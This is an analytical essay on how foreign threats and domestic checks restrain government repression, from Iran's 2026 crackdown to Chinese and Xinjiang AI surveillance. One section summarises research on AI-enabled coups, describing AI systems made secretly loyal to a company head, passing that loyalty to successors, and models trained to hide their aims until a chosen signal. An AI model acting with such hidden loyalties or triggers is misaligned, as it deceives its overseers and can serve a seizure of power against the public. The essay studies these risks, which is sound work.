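Nobody has a reliable total of the deaths. Iranian officials acknowledged 3,117 and blamed armed terrorists for many of them. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), an American group that checks deaths through activists inside Iran, reached a count of 7,002 in February (News, *Death toll in Irans recent unrest surpasses 7,000, says US rights group*, 2026). Iran Human Rights gave an early minimum of 3,428 (*At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*, 2026) and published a stricter count of 4,219 in September (Middle East Monitor, *Rights group names 4,219 killed in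 Iran protests*, 2026).

| Who gave the figure | When, in 2026 | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Human Rights | 14 January | at least 3,428 | Protesters, mostly from sources in the health ministry |
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117 | Civilians and security personnel |
| HRANA, reported by A News | 11 February | 7,002 | Includes 214 security personnel; 11,730 further cases under review |
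| Iran Human Rights, reported by Middle East Monitor | September | 4,219 | Victims identified by name, a minimum |
| Donald Trump, reported by Vilches Arguello | Not given | over 40,000 | A public claim |

The lists of names are the firmest evidence of the death toll, though they give only a minimum. HRANA had published 7,007 names by late February, according to Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026). UN investigators declined to give a total, but had "strong grounds to believe" that the true number was significantly higher than the government's figure. Several reports put it above 30,000, which is possible given the blackout and the threats against families, but is far more than anyone has documented. Even the government's figure is far more than Trump had said he would tolerate, so the differences hardly matter for judging the threat.

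### What the United States did next

On 13 January, after the worst of the shooting had ended, Trump urged Iranians to keep protesting and take over their institutions, and promised that help was on its way. The Middle East Institute described how reports the next day that the US military had evacuated some personnel from al-Udeid, its base in Qatar, made an attack look likely. No attack came that month. At a special session of the UN Human Rights Council on 23 January, Sara Hossain, who chairs the council's fact-finding mission on Iran, said the crackdown seemed to be the deadliest since the 1979 revolution (UN Geneva, 2026). The council extended the mission's mandate by two years and asked it to investigate urgently.

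Meanwhile American warships moved towards the Gulf, and American and Iranian negotiators met in February to discuss Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their airstrikes killed Khamenei and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Witnesses had blamed the Guards and the Basij militia for most of the January killings.

The threat failed to deter the massacre, though it may have delayed it. Confirmed deaths stayed in the dozens for almost two weeks, then rose into the thousands. The government may have held back because of the threat until it feared for its survival, or it may have seen no need to shoot thousands of people while the crowds were smaller. Both explanations fit the death counts equally well, and nobody can tell which is right without records of what Iranian leaders said to one another.

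Whether the United States eventually carried out the threat is also debatable. Chatham House's *Trump's objective is to force Iran into strategic submission* (January 2026) described the American aim as permanent limits on Iran's nuclear ambitions and a smaller role for Iran in the region. By late January, Trump was threatening a worse attack than the last one unless Iran accepted a deal. He did mention the dead protesters the day before the war began, so they were part of his public case, but the failed talks had been about uranium.

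Like Saddam in 1991, Khamenei may have doubted that restraint would make him safer. The United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, when there had been no massacre, and might have done so again in 2026 even if the police had treated the protesters gently. Rulers elsewhere may conclude that restraint is safer, since Khamenei was dead within two months of the massacre. But they will probably also notice that the war followed a dispute over nuclear material.

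The war harmed the people Trump had promised to rescue. UN agencies reported around 1,300 deaths in Iran by 14 March, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). The mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had committed war crimes in two strikes. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that one strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab, where Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, around 120 of them schoolchildren.

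The bombing did not end the repression either. UN News' *Iran* (2025) reports that after the Israeli strikes of June 2025, the mission had described a surge in repression and an "extraordinary spike in executions". In March 2026 the mission warned that Iranian authorities had used wartime conditions before to justify sweeping arrests, according to Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). Between that month and September, Iran executed 29 people in connection with the protests, and more than 70 others were at risk of execution. Some of these executions would surely have happened without a war, but foreign bombing lets a government present its critics as the enemy's agents, as Khamenei had done from the start.

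### Courts and sanctions

Foreign governments can make milder threats than war. In 2005 the members of the United Nations endorsed the responsibility to protect, a doctrine under which every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so, other states may act together through the Security Council. Iran's conduct seems to qualify, since the UN mission concluded in September 2026 that many of the abuses, including murder and torture, were crimes against humanity (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN: Iranian Authorities Committed Crimes Against Humanity*, 2026).

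The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council decision, so the doctrine offers very little to the citizens of those five countries, or of governments that one of the five wants to protect. MAIM depends mainly on mutual restraint between two of these countries, China and the United States.

The International Criminal Court prosecutes individuals, which gives it one advantage over threats against a whole state. A police commander may fear prison more than damage to the national economy. But neither Iran nor Assad's Syria had joined the court, so it could normally have prosecuted their officials only if the Security Council had referred the case. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. The court also has no police and relies on governments to make arrests.

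Investigations can still make punishment more likely in the long run. The UN mission interviewed 73 people for its latest report and examined satellite images, videos and medical records, and it has urged governments to preserve evidence for future trials. A junior officer with forty years ahead of him has to consider that the regime might fall in his lifetime. But for a ruler who has already given the orders, the prospect of punishment is one more reason to cling to power.

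Sanctions already in force can deter a government only if they could be tightened or lifted. Iran was under renewed economic sanctions before the protests began, and annual inflation was close to 40 per cent. The sanctions probably added to the hardship that brought people onto the streets. They also hurt ordinary Iranians more than the security forces, who tend to be paid first.

In *Trump betrays his pledge to Iran's protesters by letting clerics crush them* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer columnist preferred tighter sanctions, cyberwarfare and Starlink terminals to bombing, which she thought unlikely to topple the regime. The case for Starlink's satellite internet is the easiest to support. Most early reports of killings came from large cities where people could get around the internet shutdown with Starlink, while the massacres in many smaller cities went almost undocumented.

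Access to information may also save lives directly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *More than 4,200 Killed in the Suppression of Iran's January Protests* cites testimony collected by Iran Human Rights that many of those who went out on 9 January did not know how many people had died the night before. A satellite terminal makes a blackout less useful to the government, which is closer to deterrence by denial than to a threat of punishment.

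### Can a promise of rescue make things worse?

The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that promises of rescue can encourage revolts and so provoke the reprisals they are meant to prevent. This resembles moral hazard in economics, where insured people take more risks. A weak group normally avoids confronting a government that could crush it, but it may take that risk if it expects foreign help. If the help comes late or never, the group faces the reprisal alone.

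The Inquirer column fits this argument well. Human rights activists said Trump's words had encouraged many ordinary Iranians to come out and protest, and the columnist compared his promises to the first President Bush's 1991 call for Iraqis to rise up.

The timing limits how much the promises can be blamed for. The protests began over prices and the currency, five days before Trump first threatened to intervene. His promise that help was on its way came after 8 and 9 January, so it cannot explain the deaths on those days. It is also unclear how many Iranians would have stayed at home if he had never posted anything. Defenders of intervention can add that people with serious grievances rebel without any prospect of rescue, and that a rescuer who never promised anything would leave governments freer to kill. This seems right, but it answers only the claim that promises cause revolts on their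 own. A promise could still draw more people into a revolt already under way and make them stay longer.

The decision rule used earlier for Iraq shows how a threat can pull both ways. A foreign threat raises the expected cost of repression, but if it also encourages protesters, it raises the gain, because the government now has more to fear from letting them continue. The threat increases restraint only if

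increase in expected foreign punishment > increase in the gain from repression

In the invented example, repression without AI had an expected loss of 17 and a gain of 10, a margin of 7. Suppose a public warning raises the chance of foreign retaliation from 0.05 to 0.25. If retaliation means a loss of 40, the expected loss rises by 8 to 25. But if the warning also brings out enough protesters to double the gain from repression to 20, the margin shrinks to 5. The government is still deterred, but less strongly than before the warning. A quieter warning that left the gain at 10 would have increased the margin to 15. A foreign government that isn't sure it will act should therefore be careful about what it tells protesters, and private warnings to the regime may be safer than public ones.

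### A government can deter its people's rescuers

Foreign armies have sometimes ended a government's crimes against its people. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979, after they had killed well over a million people, and a few months later Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. But both invaders had their own grievances, because Khmer Rouge forces had raided Vietnamese villages and Amin's army had invaded Tanzania. If the two dictators had stayed within their borders, their neighbours probably would not have marched on the capital. The prospect of invasion also had not prevented the earlier killing in either country.

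The 2011 intervention in Libya comes closer to a rescue for the victims' sake. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt, when the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. A NATO-led air campaign followed, and rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October. He had agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear weapons programme, and North Korea's government has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

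None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon. No outsider has ever invaded a nuclear-armed state to stop it from killing its own people, and it is easy to see why. A foreign government will want to intervene only when

B > K + rD

where B is the value it puts on stopping the killing, K is what the operation costs, r is the chance that the target hits back at its homeland, and D is the damage that this would do. Suppose that B is 20 and K is 10. If the target has a 50 per cent chance of doing damage worth 10, the total cost is 15 and a rescue is worth attempting. If it has a 2 per cent chance of doing nuclear damage worth 10,000, the total is 210. The rescuer stays away even though it thinks a nuclear reply very unlikely, and the ruler, who can work this out too, has little reason to fear a rescue.

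Nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation. Outsiders leave most repressive governments alone, with or without the bomb, because B is usually small. Assad also relied partly on Russia's protection. Geography contributes to the contrast between Libya and North Korea, since North Korean artillery can reach Seoul. But a large nuclear arsenal makes rescue almost unthinkable even when many people abroad care a great deal about the victims.

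The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals that deter foreign intervention, which matters for deciding who should hold dangerous AI. AI could also give other governments similar protection without nuclear weapons. If a government can black out a foreign city, as in Hendrycks's example of the power grid, other states will be more reluctant to help that government's citizens. As deterrence between states becomes more stable, each government is therefore safer from outside attempts to stop what it does at home.

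### Why surveillance is harder to deter than massacre

Iran's massacre was about as clear a trigger for foreign action as there is likely to be. Surveillance seldom provides one, because a government can expand it in small steps. It might connect traffic cameras to the police one year, add face recognition the next, and later link both to phone records. No single step seems worth a war, or even a serious trade dispute, and a foreign government that did not object to one step will struggle to explain why it objects to the next. A threat needs a defined trigger, and it is hard to say which of these steps that should be.

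Surveillance is also easy to deny. The same system can be used to find stolen cars and dissidents, and outsiders would need to see officials' searches to know how they use it. Nobody can count the people who stayed at home because they thought they were being watched. By contrast, Iran could not hide that thousands of people had died, and its own officials published a figure.

Much of a government's use of AI against its own people is legal under its own laws. The United Nations' *Iran protests* reports that Iranian law requires women and girls to follow a dress code outside their homes, and that UN investigators have condemned the government's use of apps and online tools for repression. A government can present such tools as ordinary law enforcement. Most states that might threaten it also monitor communications and use cameras to find suspects, so they would have to define an offence that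 covers its conduct but not their own.

Effective surveillance could also let a government suppress protests without the killings that foreign governments threaten to punish. Trump warned Iran against killing peaceful protesters. If Iran's police had been able to identify the organisers in December and detain them quietly, there might have been no crowds on 8 January for the security forces to shoot at. The government would have kept its power, and the warning would have appeared to work.

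## What restrains governments at home, and could AI weaken it?

Foreign governments rarely bring down a dictator. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 for reasons other than a natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 whose fall he could explain. Most of what restrains a government therefore has to come from inside the country. Voters can dismiss it and judges can overrule it. It also needs people who work and pay taxes, and officials, informers and soldiers who follow its orders.

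### Voters and judges

An election lets citizens remove a government without defeating its police. It also makes losing power less dangerous for leaders. A prime minister who loses a vote can normally return to private life, partly because the courts will protect him from his successors.

Democracies commit far fewer mass killings, meaning the deliberate killing of large numbers of civilians, than dictatorships. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, attribute nearly 85 per cent of government mass killings since the fall of the Berlin Wall to dictatorships, which rule only about 40 per cent of the world's countries. If that 40 per cent held throughout the period, dictatorships committed mass killings at roughly eight times the rate of other governments. Elections and courts probably don't explain the whole gap, because two-thirds of civil wars and ethnic conflicts since the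 Second World War also broke out under authoritarian rule, and governments whose survival is threatened tend to kill civilians whatever their political system. But the gap is large enough that elections and courts are likely to explain some of it.

Elections protect a majority better than a minority. If most voters dislike an ethnic group, or never notice what the police do to it, a government may even gain votes by repressing it. The group then depends on the courts, which rely on others to enforce their rulings. When a judge orders a prisoner's release, a jailer has to open the door. Elections likewise need officials who count votes honestly and an army that accepts the winner. Courts and elections restrain a government only as long as enough of the people who work for it would refuse an order to ignore a ruling or a result.

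### The people who carry out orders

A dictator needs generals, party officials and rich supporters, and Svolik's data suggest that they are also the greatest threat to him. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 leaders Svolik counted. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20.

Svolik's explanation amounts to deterrence between a dictator and his allies. They agree to share power, but no independent court can enforce the agreement, so the allies can stop him from taking more than his share only by threatening to replace him. If he takes more several times without being replaced, he may become too strong for them to threaten, as Stalin did after his purges.

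The allies make this threat to protect their own interests, so a general who overthrows the president over a missed promotion may treat protesters no better. But insiders often turn on a ruler only after protests have made him look weak, so the count of 32 uprisings probably understates what citizens contributed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, also found that popular protest was becoming a more common way for dictators to fall, and coups a less common one.

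Ordinary soldiers matter because they would have to do the shooting. In December 1989, after nearly a decade of shortages, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timişoara. Nicolae Ceauşescu, the country's dictator, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

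In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth tried to measure how much such refusals matter, using 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Security forces counted as defecting only when they stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so individual desertions were excluded. Among nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the odds of success by about 46. A campaign with a one-in-three chance of success, or odds of 1 to 2, would then have odds of 23 to 1, a chance of about 96 per cent. The study found no clear effect for violent campaigns.

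The figure of 46 is uncertain. It is based on 94 campaigns, and the data do not record what happened first, so soldiers may have deserted some governments because those governments were already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their study's design cannot establish causation. The data also largely omit campaigns that the police crushed in their first week. About 48 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection, so a government can fall without one.

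The book that grew out of the article is now in dispute. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, claimed that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results and that others did not hold up under modest changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists an August working paper in which they defend the evidence. The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, which matters less here than what happens when soldiers refuse orders. But the finding about soldiers comes from the same data, so it deserves some caution too.

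An essay used for teaching by the online college Saylor Academy supports the same view of defections. It surveys forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014 and concludes that when mass protests are nonviolent, the military decides whether the regime survives.

Soldiers do not always refuse to fire on civilians. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in East Timor, which Indonesia had annexed, and killed more than 200 people. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that protesters may have less leverage when they differ from their opponents in religion, language or culture. A government can exploit this by sending troops from another region.

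A larger movement is probably more likely to win defections. In notes on the book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine reports that 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced them. He also highlights the book's argument that a movement which keeps its members peaceful can more credibly promise to honour a deal, which would ease the assurance problem described earlier.

Domestic checks on governments may already have weakened. According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have ended in defeat. Advanced AI cannot have caused most of these defeats, because little of it existed for most of that period.

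### Twenty units and fifteen machines

Suppose that a government needs 20 units to obey an order to fire on protesters, and that each of them refuses with a chance of 15 per cent, whatever the others do. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that all of them obey is

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. Now suppose that machines which never refuse replace 15 of the units. Only five can still refuse, and the chance that everyone obeys is

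0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

or about 44 per cent. The remaining soldiers are no more obedient than before, but the order now has to get past far fewer of them. In terms of the decision rule used for Iraq, the government has cut the chance of effective resistance at home.

A government seldom needs every unit, though, so the 4 per cent figure makes repression look more fragile than it is. On average three of the 20 would refuse. If the government can manage with 17, it has a 65 per cent chance of having enough even without machines, and a chance of over 99 per cent if 15 of the 20 are machines. Any refusals among Iran's security forces in January 2026 were evidently too few to prevent the massacre.

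It is also unrealistic to assume that units decide independently, because soldiers watch one another. A captain who would never disobey alone may disobey when he hears that the neighbouring barracks has. The economist Timur Kuran has described how people who fear the state hide what they think until others reveal their views, and can then stop hiding very quickly. In *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, cmarmitage uses this to explain why governments can look stable until shortly before they collapse.

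In one simple model, the mood in the army is bad one time in five. When it is bad, each unit has a 55 per cent chance of refusing, and otherwise a 5 per cent chance. The average chance of refusing is still 15 per cent. At the extreme, either all the units refuse or none does.

| How the human units decide | All 20 human units obey | All 20 obey when 15 are machines | At least 10 of 20 human units refuse |
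|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 44% | About 0.02% |
| Partly together | 29% | 62% | 15% |
| All or none | 85% | 85% | 15% |

When members of a government's forces tend to obey or refuse orders together, the government is more likely to get complete obedience, but also far more likely to lose half its forces at once. Something like that loss brought down Ceauşescu.

In the bottom row, the chance of full obedience stays at 85 per cent with machines, but the government loses less if there is a general refusal. It loses five units and keeps fifteen, whereas without machines it would have no army left. So if refusals tend to spread, the main effect of automation is to protect the government from a collapse like Romania's.

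### How AI could replace people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how this might happen. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which they said in April 2025 was far beyond the systems of the time. The report is about how a small group could seize a state, so not all of it applies to a government that already holds power.

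Today even a dictator has to earn and keep the loyalty of many people. AI could weaken this restraint, because a developer could train an AI workforce to follow one leader's instructions. This could happen without anyone planning a dictatorship. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but leaves unclear which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations they carry out his illegal orders.

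A leader could more easily start with the civil service. Governments often have legal powers that they do not fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour could let a leader check every critic's tax return, licence and building permit, and prosecute any violations found. Human officials can delay, refuse or tell a journalist. Replacing them with software that follows the leader's orders would remove those obstacles. This would be especially dangerous in an electoral commission, which may have to declare that the leader has lost.

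Secret loyalties are mainly a tool for seizing power. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army or the public while working for somebody else. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could have his AI researchers make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. In this scenario, those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they receive a chosen signal. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected detection to become much harder.

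A sitting government can usually give its orders openly, so it has less need for hidden loyalties, though it might still want them in software that journalists or opposition parties use. It also has reason to fear them. A ruler who replaces twenty colonels with machines from one supplier has to trust that supplier's engineers instead. Since most of the dictators in Svolik's data fell to insiders, some rulers may automate more slowly than Forethought fears, or insist on several suppliers.

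Somebody outside the government with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hack an army's machines or build drones in secret. A government with such access could use it to plan election campaigns, produce propaganda and find gaps in the constitution, while its opponents had only weaker systems. Forethought expects access to become more unequal as fewer organisations can afford to compete and as AI takes over the work of the researchers who now need access to it.

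A mild version of this already exists. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to release generally. It let selected companies, including Apple and JP Morgan Chase, use the model to repair their own systems first. This was probably sensible, but it meant one company decided who could use it to protect themselves.

The argument against exclusive access also conflicts with the case for keeping AI from terrorists. Forethought says one reason a government might put all development into a single project is to keep powerful AI from terrorists and rival states. Such a project would help nonproliferation but hurt anyone who might need to resist the people running it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), instead want many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, and democratic countries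 to share the data centres and the means of making chips. As a compromise, Forethought would restrict AI that can design weapons but share general skills in analysis and strategy as widely as possible.

Seizing a country may also take fewer machines than repressing one. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other units from intervening, while Iran's January crackdown needed armed men in many cities on the same night. Partial automation could be enough for a coup long before it was enough to repress a population. Repression and seizing power can also happen together, as when an elected president uses loyal officials, human or AI, to disable the courts and the legislature.

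### Taxes and strikes

A government that depends on taxes loses money when it ruins the people who pay them, and workers can pressure it by refusing to work. Some oil states lack this restraint. Governments that get their money from resources rather than from taxpayers tend to become less accountable, which is part of what political scientists call the resource curse. Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could one day have the same effect.

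A strike shows how the leverage would disappear. Suppose that 30 per cent of workers stop work, and that 90 per cent of the government's revenue depends on human labour. The government loses

0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

or 27 per cent of its revenue, and will probably want to negotiate. If AI has taken over so much work that only 20 per cent of revenue depends on people, the same strike costs it 6 per cent. The strikers lose their wages in both cases, so the government can now afford to wait for them to give up.

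A few workers might gain leverage over the government. If most of a country's income came from data centres, the technicians and power engineers who kept them running could do great damage by striking. But a government can pay a few thousand of these workers well and watch them closely, which it cannot do with an entire workforce.

A government that no longer needs its citizens doesn't therefore have a motive to harm them. It might well keep them comfortable, because that would be cheap and would prevent trouble. But they would lose the ability to stop it if it turned on them, except in countries with working elections. Even there, voters are better placed to demand protections while they still have economic leverage than after they have lost it.

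This is still a forecast. In late 2026, most governments are still funded mainly by taxes on what people earn and spend, and a general strike would hurt any of them. If AI replaces a large share of human work, citizens' leverage will probably fade gradually, with no single date on which they would notice they had lost it.

### What still protects citizens in late 2026

**AI systems might refuse unlawful orders too.** Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse such orders and, more tentatively, an absolute rule against autonomous weapons firing on citizens within their own country. Copies of the same model would probably all refuse together, so in the example one well-trained model could halt fifteen units. But retraining that model would remove all fifteen refusals at once, whereas officers have to win over or replace human soldiers one by one.

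Obedience to the law is also a weak safeguard where the government writes the laws. It also isn't obvious whom an AI system should believe when a president and a court disagree. Forethought points out that people wouldn't defer to a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of president and parliament, but an AI system trained to obey the court might help it take those powers.

AI companies train their commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, but as of late 2026, a government that dislikes these refusals can retrain an open-weight model to remove them. Refusals are therefore a protection that a well-meaning government could adopt, but they offer little against one that intends to repress people.

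**Machines need people.** At present this reply has more force. People have to launch, repair and supply drones and make their chips. Any of them could refuse, and a company could withdraw its service, which a government would find harder to replace than a disobedient lieutenant. But there are fewer of these people than soldiers in an army, and they work further from the demonstrators. Stephan and Chenoweth reason that soldiers hesitate to attack unarmed demonstrators because of the political and personal consequences. An engineer in a data centre may never learn which arrests his machines helped to plan, so he would not know what to refuse.

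**Citizens gain tools as well.** An AI system can help a small opposition group translate testimony, check whether a video is genuine and draft a legal complaint. The Nonviolent Action Lab has a project on AI and democracy movements. These uses are a good reason not to limit AI to governments. But they help people inform and organise themselves, which Iran's government countered by switching off the networks. Someone with a laptop could run a small open-weight model during a blackout, but it would not connect them to anyone else. The tools will probably help most where courts and newspapers still function, because a verified video can end a minister's career there.

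**AI cannot replace an army.** Forethought agrees, and nothing has disproved this so far. AI systems have become much better at software and hacking since its report came out, but building a robot that can hold a street corner, search a house and guard a prisoner is a different problem. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Even if that is right, the robots would also have to be competent. For now, a ruler who wants to clear a square still needs people who can refuse to do it.

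A ruler who uses AI has less need for informers and clerks, some of whom used to warn a neighbour or deliberately lose a page from a file. Software can already do much of their work without robots.

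## What has AI done for repression so far?

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from China. Police forces there buy surveillance technology through public contracts, and different places adopted it at different times, so researchers can compare places that had it with places that did not yet. Much of this technology is not AI. For example, a database that alerts the police when a blacklisted person buys a train ticket can be very useful for repression, but it only matches names against a list. AI here means software that has learned from data to recognise or predict something, such as whose face a camera has filmed.

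### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using a database of events extracted from news reports. They searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

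To test whether unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition, the study compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary), or about 18 incidents, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 a quarter. Purchases hardly rose before unrest and jumped just after it, so the police were probably reacting to events.

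Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate using only the unrest that weather helped to predict, since weather has no obvious connection with police budgets. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. This figure is somewhat fragile because the method divides the data at random. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, which is still close to the simpler result.

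The second question is harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a direct comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at how strongly unrest responded to weather that favoured it. In simplified form, they found

rise in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × A) × W

where W is how far the weather favours unrest and A is how much facial recognition the local police have already bought. Both count standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with average purchases, A is 0, and weather one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92. If A is 1, the same weather raises it by 0.69, a quarter less.

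The reduction was more than half where the police had also bought many surveillance cameras. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which counts against the suggestion that modern, well-run places simply have less unrest. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs.

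The main weakness is that the purchases were not random, even if the weather was. Police forces that bought more facial recognition may have changed in other ways, for example by recruiting informers. The basic estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, though it is significant with a fuller set of controls. If well-equipped police also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the figures would overstate the effect. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

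A reduction of a quarter is substantial but far from complete control. In the earlier invented example, repression became worthwhile once citizens' chance of effective resistance had fallen by nearly half, so a fall of a quarter would not have been enough. The comparison is loose because most local protests pose no danger to a government. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

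They also found that police spending on repression helped to pay for better technology. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of nearly half. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

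Exporting this software could matter more than its use in China. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that China spent decades building its system of control, while another government can now buy important parts of one ready-made. The paper mentions interest from Myanmar's military rulers and from elected governments in Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines. Its argument is plausible, but it does not measure how the imported systems affected protest in any of these countries.

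### Databases, cameras and arrests

Fewer protests could mean that surveillance frightened people, or that the police arrested the organisers beforehand. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies arrests directly, with China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security began in 1998, as its case.

The first phase of the project connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added software that searched websites for sensitive keywords. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Facial recognition came later, so Xu's results are mostly about older digital tools.

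About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in the counties of each group. Counties with a finished system spent roughly 4 to 12 per cent more than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. Some of that money must have gone on ordinary crime, so spending is a rough measure of repression.

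Arrest figures are more direct evidence. Between 2008 and 2012, 660 counties and city districts completed pilot camera systems in three waves. Xu matched them with 4,531 detentions from a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than the others did, which nearly doubled the average county's rate of 0.13.

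Recorded detentions nearly doubled, but from a very small number, so the estimate implies only about 60 extra a year across all 660 pilot areas. The true number is surely higher, because a prisoner enters the database only if a human rights group learns his name. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common, it is 0.11 by one method and 0.04 by another. By 2017 the gap between the two groups had closed. Local governments may have already arrested most of the activists they wanted, or activists may have learned to hide, but Xu's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

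Xu attributes the arrests to better information. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble has to keep everybody fairly content, for instance with clinics and farm subsidies. Once he can identify the committed opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them. Xu found that in counties with a finished first-phase system, welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less than in other counties, while security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more. If Xu's explanation is right, surveillance also harms citizens who would never have protested, because the government no longer needs to keep them content.

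Xu also found that counties with the new cameras produced about 5 per cent less grain than expected. Xu takes this as a sign that local governments had cut their support for farmers, since city cameras could hardly have affected a harvest directly. This evidence is less convincing than the evidence on arrests, because the places chosen for cameras may have been turning farmland into factories and suburbs faster than others, in ways that Xu's controls did not fully capture.

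### How Xinjiang's policing platform works

Neither study shows much of what life is like under a full surveillance system, such as the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that police run in Xinjiang. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reconstructs how that platform works from leaks, official documents and earlier investigations, as part of a comparison of six systems in six countries.

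The platform collects records on Uyghurs from almost every part of life, including biometric and medical data, electricity and other utility use, phone locations, digital messages and sales of second-hand cars. It also takes in data from surveillance cameras, some of which use software trained to recognise whether a passer-by looks Uyghur. Officials add reports by hand, for example that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

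The system then checks this information for supposed signs of danger, some of them absurd, such as changes in a person's expression or skin pores. Although the cameras rely on advanced AI, Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determine who is detained, rather than predictions learned from data. Carrozza and colleagues describe "AI-driven risk scoring" in Xinjiang, which suggests a more sophisticated method. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the system, but Sania and colleagues draw on investigations of the platform itself, so their account of detentions is probably more reliable.

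| Stage | What the software does | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Recognises faces, guesses ethnicity and joins records from many sources | Which records to connect, and what to report by hand |
| Flagging | Checks each person's record against the rules | Which ordinary acts count as suspicious |
| Detention | Produces the results that police act on | To let such rules govern detention, and to send people to re-education camps |

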